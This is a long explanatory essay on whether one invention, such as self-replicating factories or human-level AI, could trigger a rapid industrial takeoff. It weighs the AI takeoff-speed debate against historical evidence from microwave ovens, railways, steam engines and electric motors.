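# Whether a single invention can trigger a rapid industrial takeoff

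## What it would mean for one invention to cause an industrial takeoff

An industrial takeoff is a large and lasting rise in the growth rate of an economy's output. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the current doubling time of world output as roughly 25 years. Some writers expect a single breakthrough, such as a factory that can build copies of itself or an AI system that can do human work, to cut that to a few years or even one. Others reply that great inventions of the past, such as the steam engine and the electric motor, took decades and many further inventions to make whole economies grow faster.

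The speed of a takeoff determines how much anyone can do about it while it happens. Astral Codex Ten points out that in a gradual takeoff, governments and developers can see the change coming and try out weaker systems first, though no single actor controls the result. A sudden takeoff gives little warning, so people would have to prepare precautions without testing them. The first firm or state to have the technology might be able to decide what happens next.

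Versions of the claim have come from several fields. Rostow (1963), in *Leading Sectors and the Take-off*, attributed the start of sustained growth in a country to the rise of a few leading industries. In the 1980s, the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that molecular assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build products and more assemblers molecule by molecule, could transform manufacturing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, argued for a version based on self-improving AI in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. More recent versions involve automated factories. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that once AI can do the cognitive work of humans, a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss a case for doubling times of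 a week.

### The terms, with the microwave oven as an example

*How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) found no agreed quantitative definitions of the stages a new technology goes through. The simplest usage has three stages. An invention is the first working demonstration of a device, process or method, usually in a laboratory or workshop. Commercialisation is the first sale or regular commercial use of something built on the invention. Diffusion is the technology's later spread among its possible users. The stages overlap because engineers keep improving a product long after its first sale.

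Percy Spencer, an engineer at the American firm Raytheon, filed a patent in 1945 on heating food with microwaves, and the company tried an oven in a Boston restaurant. In 1947 Raytheon began selling the Radarange, a water-cooled model for commercial kitchens that stood about 1.7 metres tall and weighed 340 kilograms, according to IEEE Spectrum. Households adopted microwave ovens slowly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics records a first home model in 1955 at $1,300 and a countertop model in 1967 at $495, yet fewer than one US household in a hundred had a microwave oven in 1971. Annual US sales reached a million by 1975, and a second history in IEEE Spectrum puts ownership at 90 percent of households by 1997. Sources conflict on ownership in the late 1980s. Both that history and the Bureau of Labor Statistics give about 25 percent for 1986, while The Christian Science Monitor's *Microwaves,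 more microwaves, and more microwaves* reported almost 60 percent for 1987. Both figures can be right only if some 30 million households acquired their first oven in about a year.

"Takeoff" has three uses, and arguments go wrong when writers switch between them. In marketing research it refers to a product's sales. Golder and Tellis (1997), in *Will It Ever Fly?*, define it as the first year in which sales growth crosses a threshold that depends on existing sales, because a big percentage rise on a tiny base means little. Among the household products they studied, sales rose by over 400 percent on average at takeoff, but average market penetration was only 1.7 percent for those introduced after the Second World War. Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007), in *Creating Growth in New Markets*, date the home microwave oven's slow introductory period to 1970–1975, which puts its takeoff at about 1976.

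An economy's takeoff is a much larger event. Ranis and Fei (1961) restate Rostow's classic definition of it as a period of two or three decades in which an economy changes so that further growth becomes more or less automatic.

A takeoff of AI capability is a marked and lasting increase in how fast AI systems gain abilities. Researchers disagree about how to measure one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects gradual change, uses economic output. He predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky objects that capability could surge while output statistics barely move, for example because regulators keep self-driving cars off the roads. If Yudkowsky is right, Christiano's test could fail to detect the event they both care about.

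In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg define a "general purpose technology" as one that many industries use, that has room to keep improving, and that makes research more productive in those industries. They suggest the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor as candidates.

### Four links in the claim

For one invention to cause an industrial takeoff, it must be a large advance in itself, work at scale without decades of further investment around it, spread quickly among users, and create an industry large enough to raise growth in the whole economy.

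If an invention is only the last of many small steps, the whole series deserves the credit, and the effect on growth should have begun with the earlier steps. Christiano holds roughly this view, arguing that anyone who can build a remarkable thing today could probably have built a slightly worse but still useful version a little earlier. Yudkowsky replies with the atomic bomb and the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which was the first that could fly at all and did not succeed by having a bigger wingspan than the failures before it. History contains cases of both sorts, so the question is how common each is. Even an abrupt advance in what engineers can do may reach users gradually, because the first version that works often works badly. Agarwal and Bayus (2002), in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, attribute low early sales to the primitive form of the first commercial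 versions. The first commercial microwave oven, which weighed 340 kilograms, fits their account well.

A technology also needs complementary investment in buildings, skills, organisation and further inventions before it delivers its full benefit. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) lists reasons why sales stay low after a product is essentially complete, and many are of this kind. Mobile phones need transmission towers and computers need software. Manufacturers need time to reach acceptable yields, and someone has to organise distribution. A general purpose technology depends even more on such investment, because on Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's definition part of its benefit comes from inventions that other industries have yet to make. The breadth that would let it move a whole economy therefore also increases the number of complements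 it needs. Binder in effect argues that AI and robotics would be exempt from this constraint. If AI can do the work and robots can build more robots, the new sector produces its own workers, and the labour shortage that limits ordinary factory-building disappears.

Adoption can lag even when everything else is in place. Kohli and colleagues mention customers who are tied to older products by contract, who want to justify past spending, or who wait because they expect a better and cheaper version soon. Large firms sometimes hold a product back to protect the one they already sell. Binder accepts that integration would take time but thinks it could only delay an industrial explosion. He writes that a few years of diffusion are negligible compared with the uncertainty over whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and that AI workers would enter the economy more like skilled recruits than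 like cars or trains. This argument supports an eventual explosion better than a sudden one, because those few years matter to anyone asking how long society would have to adapt.

An industry's contribution to economic growth is its share of output multiplied by its own growth rate, so an industry with 1 percent of output that doubles in a year adds one percentage point. If it kept doubling every year while everything else stood still, it would overtake the rest of the economy in the seventh year. Usually demand runs out first, as it did for microwave ovens once most kitchens had one. Binder argues that demand for physical goods in general could grow much more, since bringing the whole world to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But tenfold growth is little more than three doublings, so even on his figures later doublings would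 need another source of demand, such as military competition or goods that do not yet exist.

Accelerations of the whole economy are very rare. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson counts only three modes of growth in human history: foraging, when the economy doubled every quarter of a million years; farming, when it doubled about every thousand years; and industry, with a doubling time of fifteen years. (Astral Codex Ten puts the present doubling time at 25 years.) Three is a tiny number compared with how many inventions people have made. Hanson adds, however, that each transition took less time than one doubling of the older economy, so the record gives some support to the idea that accelerations are fast as well as rare.

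Because all four links have to hold, the whole claim can be no more likely than the weakest link. If each link had even odds and they were independent, the claim would have one chance in sixteen. They are not independent, because a factory that builds factories would supply much of its own complementary investment and also grow large. The outcome also depends on which link fails. If the advance were gradual, growth could still become extremely fast, but no single invention would have caused it. Christiano expects output to double in four years and later in one, but still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Slow investment or slow adoption would delay a takeoff or stretch it out, and if the industry stayed small, the economy would not take off at all.

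### Whether the first holder keeps the lead

A takeoff could happen without leaving anyone permanently ahead, so whether it would create a lasting lead is a separate question. If output in two countries doubles every *T* years and one starts *L* years before the other, the leader's output remains 2^(*L*/*T*) times the follower's. Binder's example is a two-year head start with output doubling yearly, which gives a factor of four. He finds a doubling time of 20 months in an economy that reinvests only half its output, and the same head start then gives a factor of about 2.3. At the present world doubling time of 25 years, it gives a lead of 6 percent. Because fast growth turns a short delay into a large gap, Davidson and MacAskill ask whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined.

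The formula assumes that the follower cannot buy, copy or license the invention. Inventors have often failed to prevent this, or have not wanted to. Raytheon licensed its microwave oven to the Tappan Stove Company for the home market, and by 1976, according to IEEE Spectrum, 17 percent of Japanese families owned a microwave oven, compared with 4 percent of American families. Bell Laboratories, in the United States, built the first practical silicon solar cell, but Gross and colleagues chose Germany as the early market for tracking grid-connected solar power. Bayus and colleagues counted as many as 93 firms in the American personal computer market before sales took off. These cases are weaker evidence about self-replicating factories than they may seem, because owning more ovens does not help anyone make ovens faster.

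### Where to start the clock

How long a technology took to develop depends on the starting date, and reasonable choices differ by decades. Gross and colleagues illustrate this with the solar cell. Scientists established the photovoltaic effect, by which light produces an electric current, in selenium in the late 1870s. Bell Laboratories made its silicon cell in 1954 and a year later was using a module of such cells to power telephone lines in Georgia. The lag from the silicon cell to the telephone lines is one year, but Gross and colleagues count from the same cell to the first commercial supply to the grid and get 37 years.

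Researchers also use different rules to date inventions. Gross and colleagues generally use the first laboratory test, which is close to the usage adopted above. Kohli and colleagues use the last patent filed before launch, a date they chose to be late so that their estimates of the lag would be conservative. This rule dates the zipper to 1913, although its first patent dates from 1893 and sales did not take off until the 1930s. Researchers also disagree about when products were first sold. Kohli and colleagues put the launch of the microwave oven in 1955, while Bayus and colleagues begin its introductory period in 1970. The table below combines dates from these studies and adds the 1947 Radarange.

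| Technology and end point | From the principle or concept | From the invention | From the first product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar cell, to commercial grid supply in Germany (1991) | over 110 years (late 1870s) | 37 years (1954) | 36 years (1955) |
| Personal computer, to US sales takeoff (1982) | about 30 years (1950s) | 20 years (1962) | 8 years (1974) |
| Home microwave oven, to US sales takeoff (1976) | no date given | 31 years (1945) | 29 years (1947), 21 (1955) or 6 (1970) |

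Definitions of the end point vary just as much. Gross and colleagues collected definitions of widespread use ranging from 1 to 50 percent of the possible market, and they settled on 20 percent of a technology's peak.

Both sides of the takeoff debate can benefit from this, often without meaning to. Binder starts counting when AI can already do human cognitive work at a competitive cost. Sceptics usually measure the long historical lags they cite from a device's first demonstration, when it was crude and expensive. A fair comparison would date AI from its own early demonstrations, or else date the older technologies from when they were good enough to compete, and many of them look quick by the second method. Yudkowsky similarly expected the passage to superintelligence to take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts measuring, according to Astral Codex Ten's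 summary.

### The kinds of evidence

Counterfactual history, in which economic historians estimate what a country would have lost without steam engines or railways, bears most directly on the size of the industry. Case studies of electric motors and computers show how long complementary investment can take, and studies of laboratory discoveries that quickly became industries show when it can be quick. Other studies measure how long many products took to be commercialised and to spread, though the results depend on the choice of dates. Researchers have also counted the cases in which an invention broke a long-run trend, to learn how often an invention is a large advance in its own right.

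Evidence about machines that improve or reproduce themselves is less direct. Some of it is analogy, either to computing, where engineers use each generation of tools to design the next, or to biology, where the usual examples are replicators and human brains. Growth calculations estimate how fast such machines could multiply and how much the slowest task would slow them down. The spread of AI since 2022 is a test of adoption and complementary investment for the technology most in dispute, but the result is not yet known.

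## Counterfactual estimates for steam engines and railways

Rostow's theory of growth is the best-known historical case for a takeoff led by one or a few industries. He set it out in a 1956 article and then in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), which places every society in one of five stages: traditional society, the preconditions for take-off, take-off, the drive to maturity, and high mass consumption. During take-off, the owners of the leading industries reinvest much of their profit. These industries also need workers, materials and services, so growth spreads to their suppliers. Rostow expected investment to rise from about 5 percent of national income to 10 percent or more. He dated Britain's take-off to the two decades after 1783, with cotton textiles in the lead, and America's to the decades before 1860, with railways in the lead.

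If Rostow was right, an economy would have grown much less without its leading industry. To test this, economic historians calculate what the same work would have cost with the next-best technology.

### Fogel's test of the American railways

Robert Fogel, an American economic historian, made the first such estimate in the early 1960s. Many historians thought the importance of railways was obvious because nearly everyone used them, and Rostow had called them "decisive" for America's take-off. Fogel replied that wide use proves little. Had railways been only slightly cheaper than canals, shippers would still have switched to them, and the country would have gained almost nothing. He needed a measure that combined how much the railways carried with how much they cut costs. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, reviews the one he invented:

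social saving = (cost per unit without the invention − cost per unit with it) × quantity ÷ national income

Suppose railways carry a billion ton-miles of freight a year at 1 cent per ton-mile, and that canals and wagons would have cost 3 cents. The social saving is $20 million a year. If national income is $1 billion, the saving equals 2 percent of it.

The formula uses the quantity the railways actually carried. At 3 cents people would have shipped less, giving up the shipments they valued least, so the formula overstates their loss. Fogel wanted an overestimate because if even an upper limit was small, railways could not have been indispensable.

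Fogel's results for 1890 depended heavily on what he assumed would replace railways. If wagons had been the only alternative, Americans would have lost more than a third of national income. But boats already connected the main farming regions with the cities of the East, so for farm produce moving between regions the saving from railways was only about 1 percent of national income. Most of the gain came from places where railways replaced wagons, so Fogel considered what Americans would have built instead. Using topographical maps, he planned 37 extra canals totaling 5,000 miles. He also assumed that roads would have been better and that farmers would have abandoned land too far from water to farm profitably. With these adjustments, the saving on farm produce moving within regions fell as low as 0.8 percent of national output. Extending his unadjusted figures to all freight, Fogel put the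 value of railways at no more than 4.7 percent of national output. Spread over the sixty years since the first American lines opened, that is less than 0.1 percentage points of growth a year.

Albert Fishlow, working at the same time, estimated about twice Fogel's figure for 1890. He found that the busy trunk lines produced only 8 percent of the saving, because canals already served their routes. Later studies of other countries mostly fit this pattern. Freight railways saved Britain about 4 percent of national income in 1865, while estimates for Mexico and Brazil, which had few canals, range from about 20 to 40 percent. China is an exception, at 0.5 percent in 1933, perhaps because it had built so few lines. Leunig warns against fine comparisons between studies by different authors for different dates, but it is plausible that the same invention can be worth ten times as much to a country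 with poor alternatives.

### Passengers, markets and misallocated resources

Fogel's 4.7 percent leaves out passengers. Leunig (2006), in *Time is Money*, estimates what passengers gained from railways in England and Wales between 1843 and 1912. He assumes that without trains, first-class passengers would have hired private carriages, second-class passengers would have taken stage coaches, and third-class passengers would have walked. In 1865 a third-class ticket cost about one old penny a mile. Walkers covered 2.5 miles an hour and rail passengers about 17, allowing for infrequent trains, so the train saved roughly 20 minutes a mile. That time was worth about 2.2 pence at the wages these passengers earned.

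By 1912 railways were saving passengers 5 billion hours a year, about as much time as 1.8 million people spent at work. Leunig puts the social saving at 14 percent of GDP, with 10 points from time saved and 4 from lower fares. His estimate falls to 6 percent once he allows for trips people would not have made without railways. Much of the time saved was leisure, which people value but GDP omits, so the figure does not show how much output the country would have lost. The saving also grew slowly, from only 1.5 percent in the early 1840s, and much of the increase came after 1870, when railway companies began to treat cheap mass travel as their main business.

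Cheaper transport also affects people who never buy a ticket or pay a freight bill. In 1969 the economic historian Paul David argued that railways let factories serve larger markets and so produce each item more cheaply. He suggested that the total benefit might be ten times the social saving, though he named no industry that had gained in this way. Leunig gives the example of Sears, a retailer that depended on fast, reliable delivery and whose 1897 mail-order catalogue ran to 786 pages.

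Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, which shares its title with Fogel's book, measured the effect of larger markets through the price of farmland. They calculated each county's "market access", which is approximately

market access of county *c* = sum over all other counties *d* of *L<sub>d</sub>* × *τ<sub>cd</sub>*<sup>−*θ*</sup>

Here *L* is a county's population, *τ* is the delivered price of a good divided by its price at the factory gate, and *θ* sets how sharply trade falls as transport costs rise. With *θ* at about 3, a market where transport doubles the price counts for an eighth as much as an equally large market with no transport costs. Donaldson and Hornbeck compared changes in market access with changes in land values between 1870 and 1890. They estimate that removing every railway in 1890 would have cut the value of farmland by 60 percent,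 an annual loss of 3.2 percent of national output. Land values reflect the total gain from railways in their model because workers move until they are equally well off everywhere, so only the owners of land, which cannot move, benefit.

This loss is close to Fogel's estimate, but the two studies' findings on canals differ. In Donaldson and Hornbeck's 2013 working paper, extra waterways would have offset only 13 percent of the loss, and better country roads 20 percent.

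All of these calculations assume that businesses already used as much labour and material as was worth using. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, drop that assumption. In census records, they found that manufacturers in the average county spent about 80 cents on inputs for each dollar of revenue. These businesses were too small, perhaps because of market power or a shortage of credit. If a railway leads a mill with $100 of revenue and $80 of costs to double in size, its costs rise by $80 and its revenue by $100. The extra $20 does not appear in freight bills or land prices.

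To estimate the national loss, they multiply the average gap between what inputs produce and what they cost (0.132 of revenue) by the fall in inputs without railways (1.11 in logarithms, or about two thirds) and by the ratio of total sales to national income (1.6). This gives a loss of about 21 percent, which rises to 26.7 percent when differences between counties are included. Fogel's canals would have prevented only 12 percent of that loss. Hornbeck (2025), in *Amplified Gains from Transportation*, repeats both results, as losses of 27 percent of GDP without railways and 24 percent with the canals in their place.

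Hornbeck and Rotemberg's estimate of a 26.7 percent loss is large mainly because they assume the United States would have had 66 percent fewer people without railways. In their model, migrants would have come only as long as real wages stayed the same. Those who stayed away would still have worked elsewhere, so the 26.7 percent is a loss to the United States, not to the world. With population fixed, the productivity loss is 5.5 percent on top of the extra transport costs, though workers' real wages fall by about a third as they crowd onto land near navigable water. The 26.7 percent figure also depends on a guess that farms were as inefficiently small as factories. If only factories were too small, the loss with the smaller population would be 16.5 percent.

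| Estimate | What happens without railways | Loss, as a share of national output |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel, US freight, 1890 | Shippers send the same goods at higher cost | at most 4.7% |
| Leunig, passengers in England and Wales, 1912 | Passengers make the same trips, more slowly | 14% (6% if they make fewer trips) |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck, US, 1890 | Farmland loses value | 3.2% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, US, 1890 | Workers and materials move to less productive places | 5.5%, plus transport costs |
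| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, US, 1890 | The country also has 66% fewer people | 26.7% |

The estimates differ because each author lets different things change. Fogel's figure is the right one for judging whether the country could have moved its freight without railways, but it is too low as an estimate of their whole effect on American growth, because railways also helped bring in the people who made the economy large. An invention that lets an economy use many more workers and materials can have a larger effect than one that only lowers a cost. Binder's case for automated factories relies on the same reasoning.

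Even the largest estimate implies a slow gain. Hornbeck and Rotemberg calculated that productivity in 1890 would have been 22.3 percent lower with the railway network of 1850, 15.6 percent lower with that of 1860, 9.9 percent lower with that of 1870 and 2.6 percent lower with that of 1880. No decade of building added much more than 7 percentage points, or 0.7 a year. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also put the return to society at 48 percent a year on the money invested, of which the railway companies received only 7 percent.

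### The steam engine from Savery to high pressure

More than a century of work on steam engines came before the railways. In 1698, Thomas Savery patented a steam pump that had no piston. Steam condensed inside a vessel, and the resulting partial vacuum drew water up a pipe. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 created the vacuum beneath a piston, so that atmospheric pressure drove the piston down and worked a mine pump. Each stroke heated and then cooled the whole cylinder, which wasted most of the fuel. In 1769, James Watt patented an engine that condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot.

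Watt's engines worked at low pressure. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, describes how Arthur Woolf pioneered high-pressure engines in the early nineteenth century in Cornwall, where coal was expensive. They did not pay in textile mills until engineers developed a better boiler in the early 1840s. Producing one horsepower for an hour took about 30 pounds of coal with a Newcomen engine, 12.5 with Watt's, 5 with the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 by the early twentieth. (Crafts prints these as yearly amounts, but they make sense only per hour.)

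The table shows the historian John Kanefsky's estimates of the horsepower installed in Britain and Crafts's figures for the yearly cost of steam power. The costs are for a mill near Manchester, except the 1760 figure, which is for a mine pump.

| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water (horsepower) | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
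| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 (1910) |

Steam power doubled about every 14 years between 1760 and 1830, and about every 11 years over the next four decades. That is fast growth for an industry, but it began from almost nothing. Steam did not match water power until 1830, six decades after Watt's patent, when steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of Britain's capital stock. In 1870, mining and cotton textiles still used almost half of all steam power.

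### Steam's contribution to British growth

In 1978, Nick von Tunzelmann applied Fogel's method to steam and estimated that all of Britain's steam engines saved about 0.2 percent of GDP in 1800, with Watt's improvements accounting for about half of that. A later study found that turnpikes (toll roads) were worth at least 1.65 percent of national income in 1815. Leunig points out that 1800 is an early date for judging steam. The saving must have grown as engines became cheaper to run and factories came to need more power than rivers could supply.

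A social saving describes a single year. To follow steam over time, Crafts used growth accounting, which divides growth in output per worker between additional capital and higher productivity. He separates steam from everything else:

steam's contribution = (steam engines' share of national income × growth of steam horsepower per worker) + yearly savings from better engines, as a share of GDP

Between 1870 and 1910, income from steam engines made up 2.2 percent of national income, and steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to annual growth of 0.09 percentage points. Better engines also saved 1.84 percent of GDP over the forty years, which adds about 0.05 points a year and brings the total to 0.14 points a year. Crafts made a similar calculation for railways.

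| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Britain's economy accelerated at about the time Rostow said, with GDP growth rising from 0.6 percent a year in 1760–1780 to 1.7 percent in 1780–1831. But steam contributed almost nothing to this, and most of the growth came from more capital and more workers. The figures do not test Rostow's claim about cotton, because steam and cotton were largely separate in those years. Von Tunzelmann observed that inventors had originally developed the main textile machines for other sources of power.

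Steam contributed most to growth in 1850–1870, about a hundred years after Watt's invention, according to *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004). *The sources of British economic growth since the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2023), which uses revised data for the whole economy, also finds that British productivity growth peaked in the third quarter of the nineteenth century. Railways developed much faster than stationary engines. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. By the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track, and by 1855 the railways' capital equalled 30 percent of a year's GDP. A mature invention can therefore spread quickly in a new use, but even in their best twenty years the railways added only about a quarter of a percentage point to growth.

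Growth accounting exaggerates what Britain would have lost without steam engines, because it treats the money and labour that went into steam as if they would otherwise have stood idle. But it also understates steam's contribution by leaving out benefits to others that the users of steam did not pay for. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg, in *A General Purpose Technology at Work*, study one such benefit in the United States. Water power was cheap but tied factories to places with suitable rivers, whereas the efficient Corliss engine let manufacturers move to cities. Crafts thinks that benefits of this kind were probably larger after 1850 than before, so counting them would increase the estimate of steam's importance but would not make its effects appear any sooner.

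### Large inventions and small improvements

In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), the economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguishes between "macroinventions", radical new ideas without clear precedent, and "microinventions", small steps that improve or adapt existing techniques. He accepts that small improvements account for most gains in productivity, but argues that without rare large inventions, engineers would eventually run out of improvements worth making. The opposing view is that a large invention is mostly a label historians attach to one step in a long series.

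Figures for coal use can support giving most of the credit either to Watt's engine or to later improvements. Fuel use per horsepower fell by a factor of 15 from Newcomen's engines to those of the early twentieth century. Watt's engine accounts for a factor of 2.4 and later improvements for a factor of about 6, which suggests that most of the progress came after Watt. But Watt's engine saved 17.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while all later improvements together saved only 10.5. Both comparisons start from Newcomen's engine and so leave out his contribution, though no series of improvements to a waterwheel would have led to it. Because each improvement multiplied the value of earlier ones, there is no correct way to divide the total among them.

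Newcomen's engine is a good example of a macroinvention, yet almost ninety years later all of Britain's steam engines were worth about 0.2 percent of GDP. The growth came once smaller improvements had made steam power cheap. Mokyr may be right that the macroinvention was necessary, but it did not set off a rapid takeoff in economic output.

Some innovations have paid off much sooner. Leunig gives the example of Henry Ford's production line. Between 1909 and 1916 Ford cut the price of the Model T from $960 to $360, a fall of $786 in 1916 dollars. Multiplied by the 577,036 cars he sold in 1916, this gives a social saving of $453 million, or about 1 percent of American GDP after only seven years. This is a generous estimate, because it credits the production line with the entire price cut and many buyers would not have paid the old price. If demand had fallen in proportion to the rise in price,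 the gain would have been about half as large, but still several times what steam was worth to Britain in 1800. Ford already had a working product and paying customers, which Newcomen and Watt largely had to create.

### What a counterfactual cannot show

Social saving is least reliable for the inventions that matter most to the takeoff debate. It comes close to people's true gain when a price falls slightly and they already bought nearly as much. When the price collapses and use multiplies, it overstates the gain because it applies the full price drop to many purchases that nobody would have made at the old price. Leunig works through one estimate for British rail passengers in 1865, in which the cost of travel fell to an eighth and the social saving was 4.5 times the benefit to passengers.

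The method also requires a guess about how the older technology would have developed. Fogel assumed his canals would have roughly the same costs as existing ones, but more traffic might have congested them or justified larger and cheaper boats. Sixty years without railways would also have given engineers a strong reason to improve road vehicles, and nobody knows how much they would have improved them.

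An invention's effect on later inventions is harder to estimate. Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of thermodynamics in 1824 by asking how much work an engine could obtain from heat, and according to Crafts, the science of heat later explained why high-pressure engines were better. No estimate of the coal or freight costs saved in one year includes such effects. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also leave out any effect of railways on innovation. They note that patenting rose where railways came, though partly because people filed more low-quality patents.

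Even a small effect on invention could outweigh everything counted in these calculations. If railways led to inventions that added just 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, output after sixty years would be about 6 percent higher, more than Fogel's upper limit for all freight. But without railways the same people might have invented other things, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. Comparing costs in a single year is not enough to determine which.

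## Electric motors and computers: why productivity rose decades later

Steam engines added most to British growth about a century after Watt's patent, partly because steam power stayed expensive for so long. Electric motors improved much faster, yet American factories took about forty years to gain much from them. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) used that delay to explain how productivity could be growing more slowly than before even though companies had been buying computers for decades.

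Edison's light bulb dates from 1879 and his first central power stations from 1881. According to David's figures, repeated in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), 3 percent of American homes had electric light at the turn of the century, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50 percent. David remarked that an observer in 1900 was as many years from Edison's first bulbs and power stations as he himself was from the first microprocessors. Electricity's effect on productivity would have seemed disappointing in 1900.

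### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) reconstructs the switch to electric motors from the reports of engineers who took part in it. In most nineteenth-century factories, one steam engine or waterwheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were working, and turning them used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

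At first, owners replaced only the steam engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single electric motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but work on the factory floor did not change.

During the 1890s some factories installed several motors, each turning a short shaft for a group of machines. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. Managers could switch off one workshop while another kept running, and they could put workshops in wings that a long shaft could not easily have reached. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel for generating electricity made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the saving was less than 1 percent of total cost.

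The last step was to give every machine its own motor, which engineers called unit drive. This usually cost more to install because each motor had to be strong enough for its machine's heaviest load, so together the motors often needed five to seven times the capacity of one motor driving the same group. But managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled shorter distances. With the shafts gone, overhead cranes could move loads anywhere in the building, and roofs could be lighter. Pethokoukis cites the economist Hal Varian's point that companies could also build modular, single-storey factories.

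In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that manufacturers had told him electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These were early adopters talking to engineers, so successes were probably overrepresented, but even a gain a quarter as large would have been worth far more than the savings on coal. Most of the motor's benefit came from letting manufacturers reorganise their factories, a complementary investment that each had to make separately.

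### Why owners waited

David's main explanation for the delay is that it did not pay to replace factories that still worked. Suppose an old steam-driven factory costs 90 cents per unit to run, while a new electric factory costs 75 cents per unit to run plus 20 cents per unit to build. Someone with no factory would build the electric one, because a new steam factory would cost 90 cents plus its own construction. Someone who already owns a steam factory cannot recover what it cost to build, so they keep running it at 90 cents rather than switch to electric at 95. They switch when the old factory wears out, or when the full cost of electric production falls below 90 cents.

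Devine found that power companies had more success selling electricity to firms that were putting up new buildings than to firms that already generated their own power. In 1962, a shoe factory in Maine was still using its old shafts, driven by an electric motor.

How long an industry waits therefore depends on how fast it grows. Output in the fastest-growing American industries of the early twentieth century, such as transport equipment and petroleum refining, rose by about 10 percent a year. If capacity grows at that rate, it doubles in about seven years, so half of it is less than seven years old even if nobody scraps anything. At 2 percent growth, this takes 35 years. In an economy that doubled every year, old plant would soon be a tiny part of the total. Old plant could therefore delay the start of a takeoff in output much more than it could slow one already under way.

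Even firms with new buildings had to wait for other people's inventions and investments. In 1901 most toolmakers still designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their products to unit drive. Alternating-current motors were cheap and simple, but their speed was hard to vary, so they suited specialised machines that manufacturers were only beginning to adopt. Reliable outside power came later still. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity themselves, while by 1919 power companies supplied 57 percent. David adds that architects and electrical engineers had to learn how to design the new factories, one industry and one site at a time.

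### How well the dates fit

The table combines Devine's figures for productivity in American manufacturing with the share of power for factory machinery that came from electric motors. The 1889 share comes from David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
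|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

From 1899 to 1919, electric motors came to supply about half of the mechanical power in factories, yet output per hour grew by only 1.2 percent a year. In the next decade, it grew by 5.6 percent a year, and output per unit of capital, which had fallen for forty years, rose by half.

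David argues that a late effect is what one should expect, because a cost-saving technology does most for productivity growth only after it has passed the halfway mark. A simple model gives the reason. Suppose a new method cuts costs by a fraction *s*, and a share *f* of production uses it. Average cost is then 1 − *sf*, and

productivity growth = *s* × yearly rise in *f* ÷ (1 − *sf*)

If the method spreads along a symmetrical S-shaped curve, the share of production using it, *f*, rises fastest when it reaches one half. Productivity growth peaks slightly later because average cost falls as the method spreads. If the method cuts costs by 30 percent, the peak comes when *f* is 54 percent.

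But this cannot explain the sudden jump in the 1920s. The motors' share rose by about 28 percentage points in the 1910s and 25 in the 1920s, so with a saving of 30 percent the formula gives about 0.9 percent a year in both decades. David instead uses the motors that drove tools and machines on the factory floor as a sign of unit drive. He found that their spread was strongly associated with the productivity surge of 1919–1929. But according to Devine, nobody collected comprehensive data on how factories distributed their power. He dates the spread of unit drive from engineering debates, textbooks and the design of machines.

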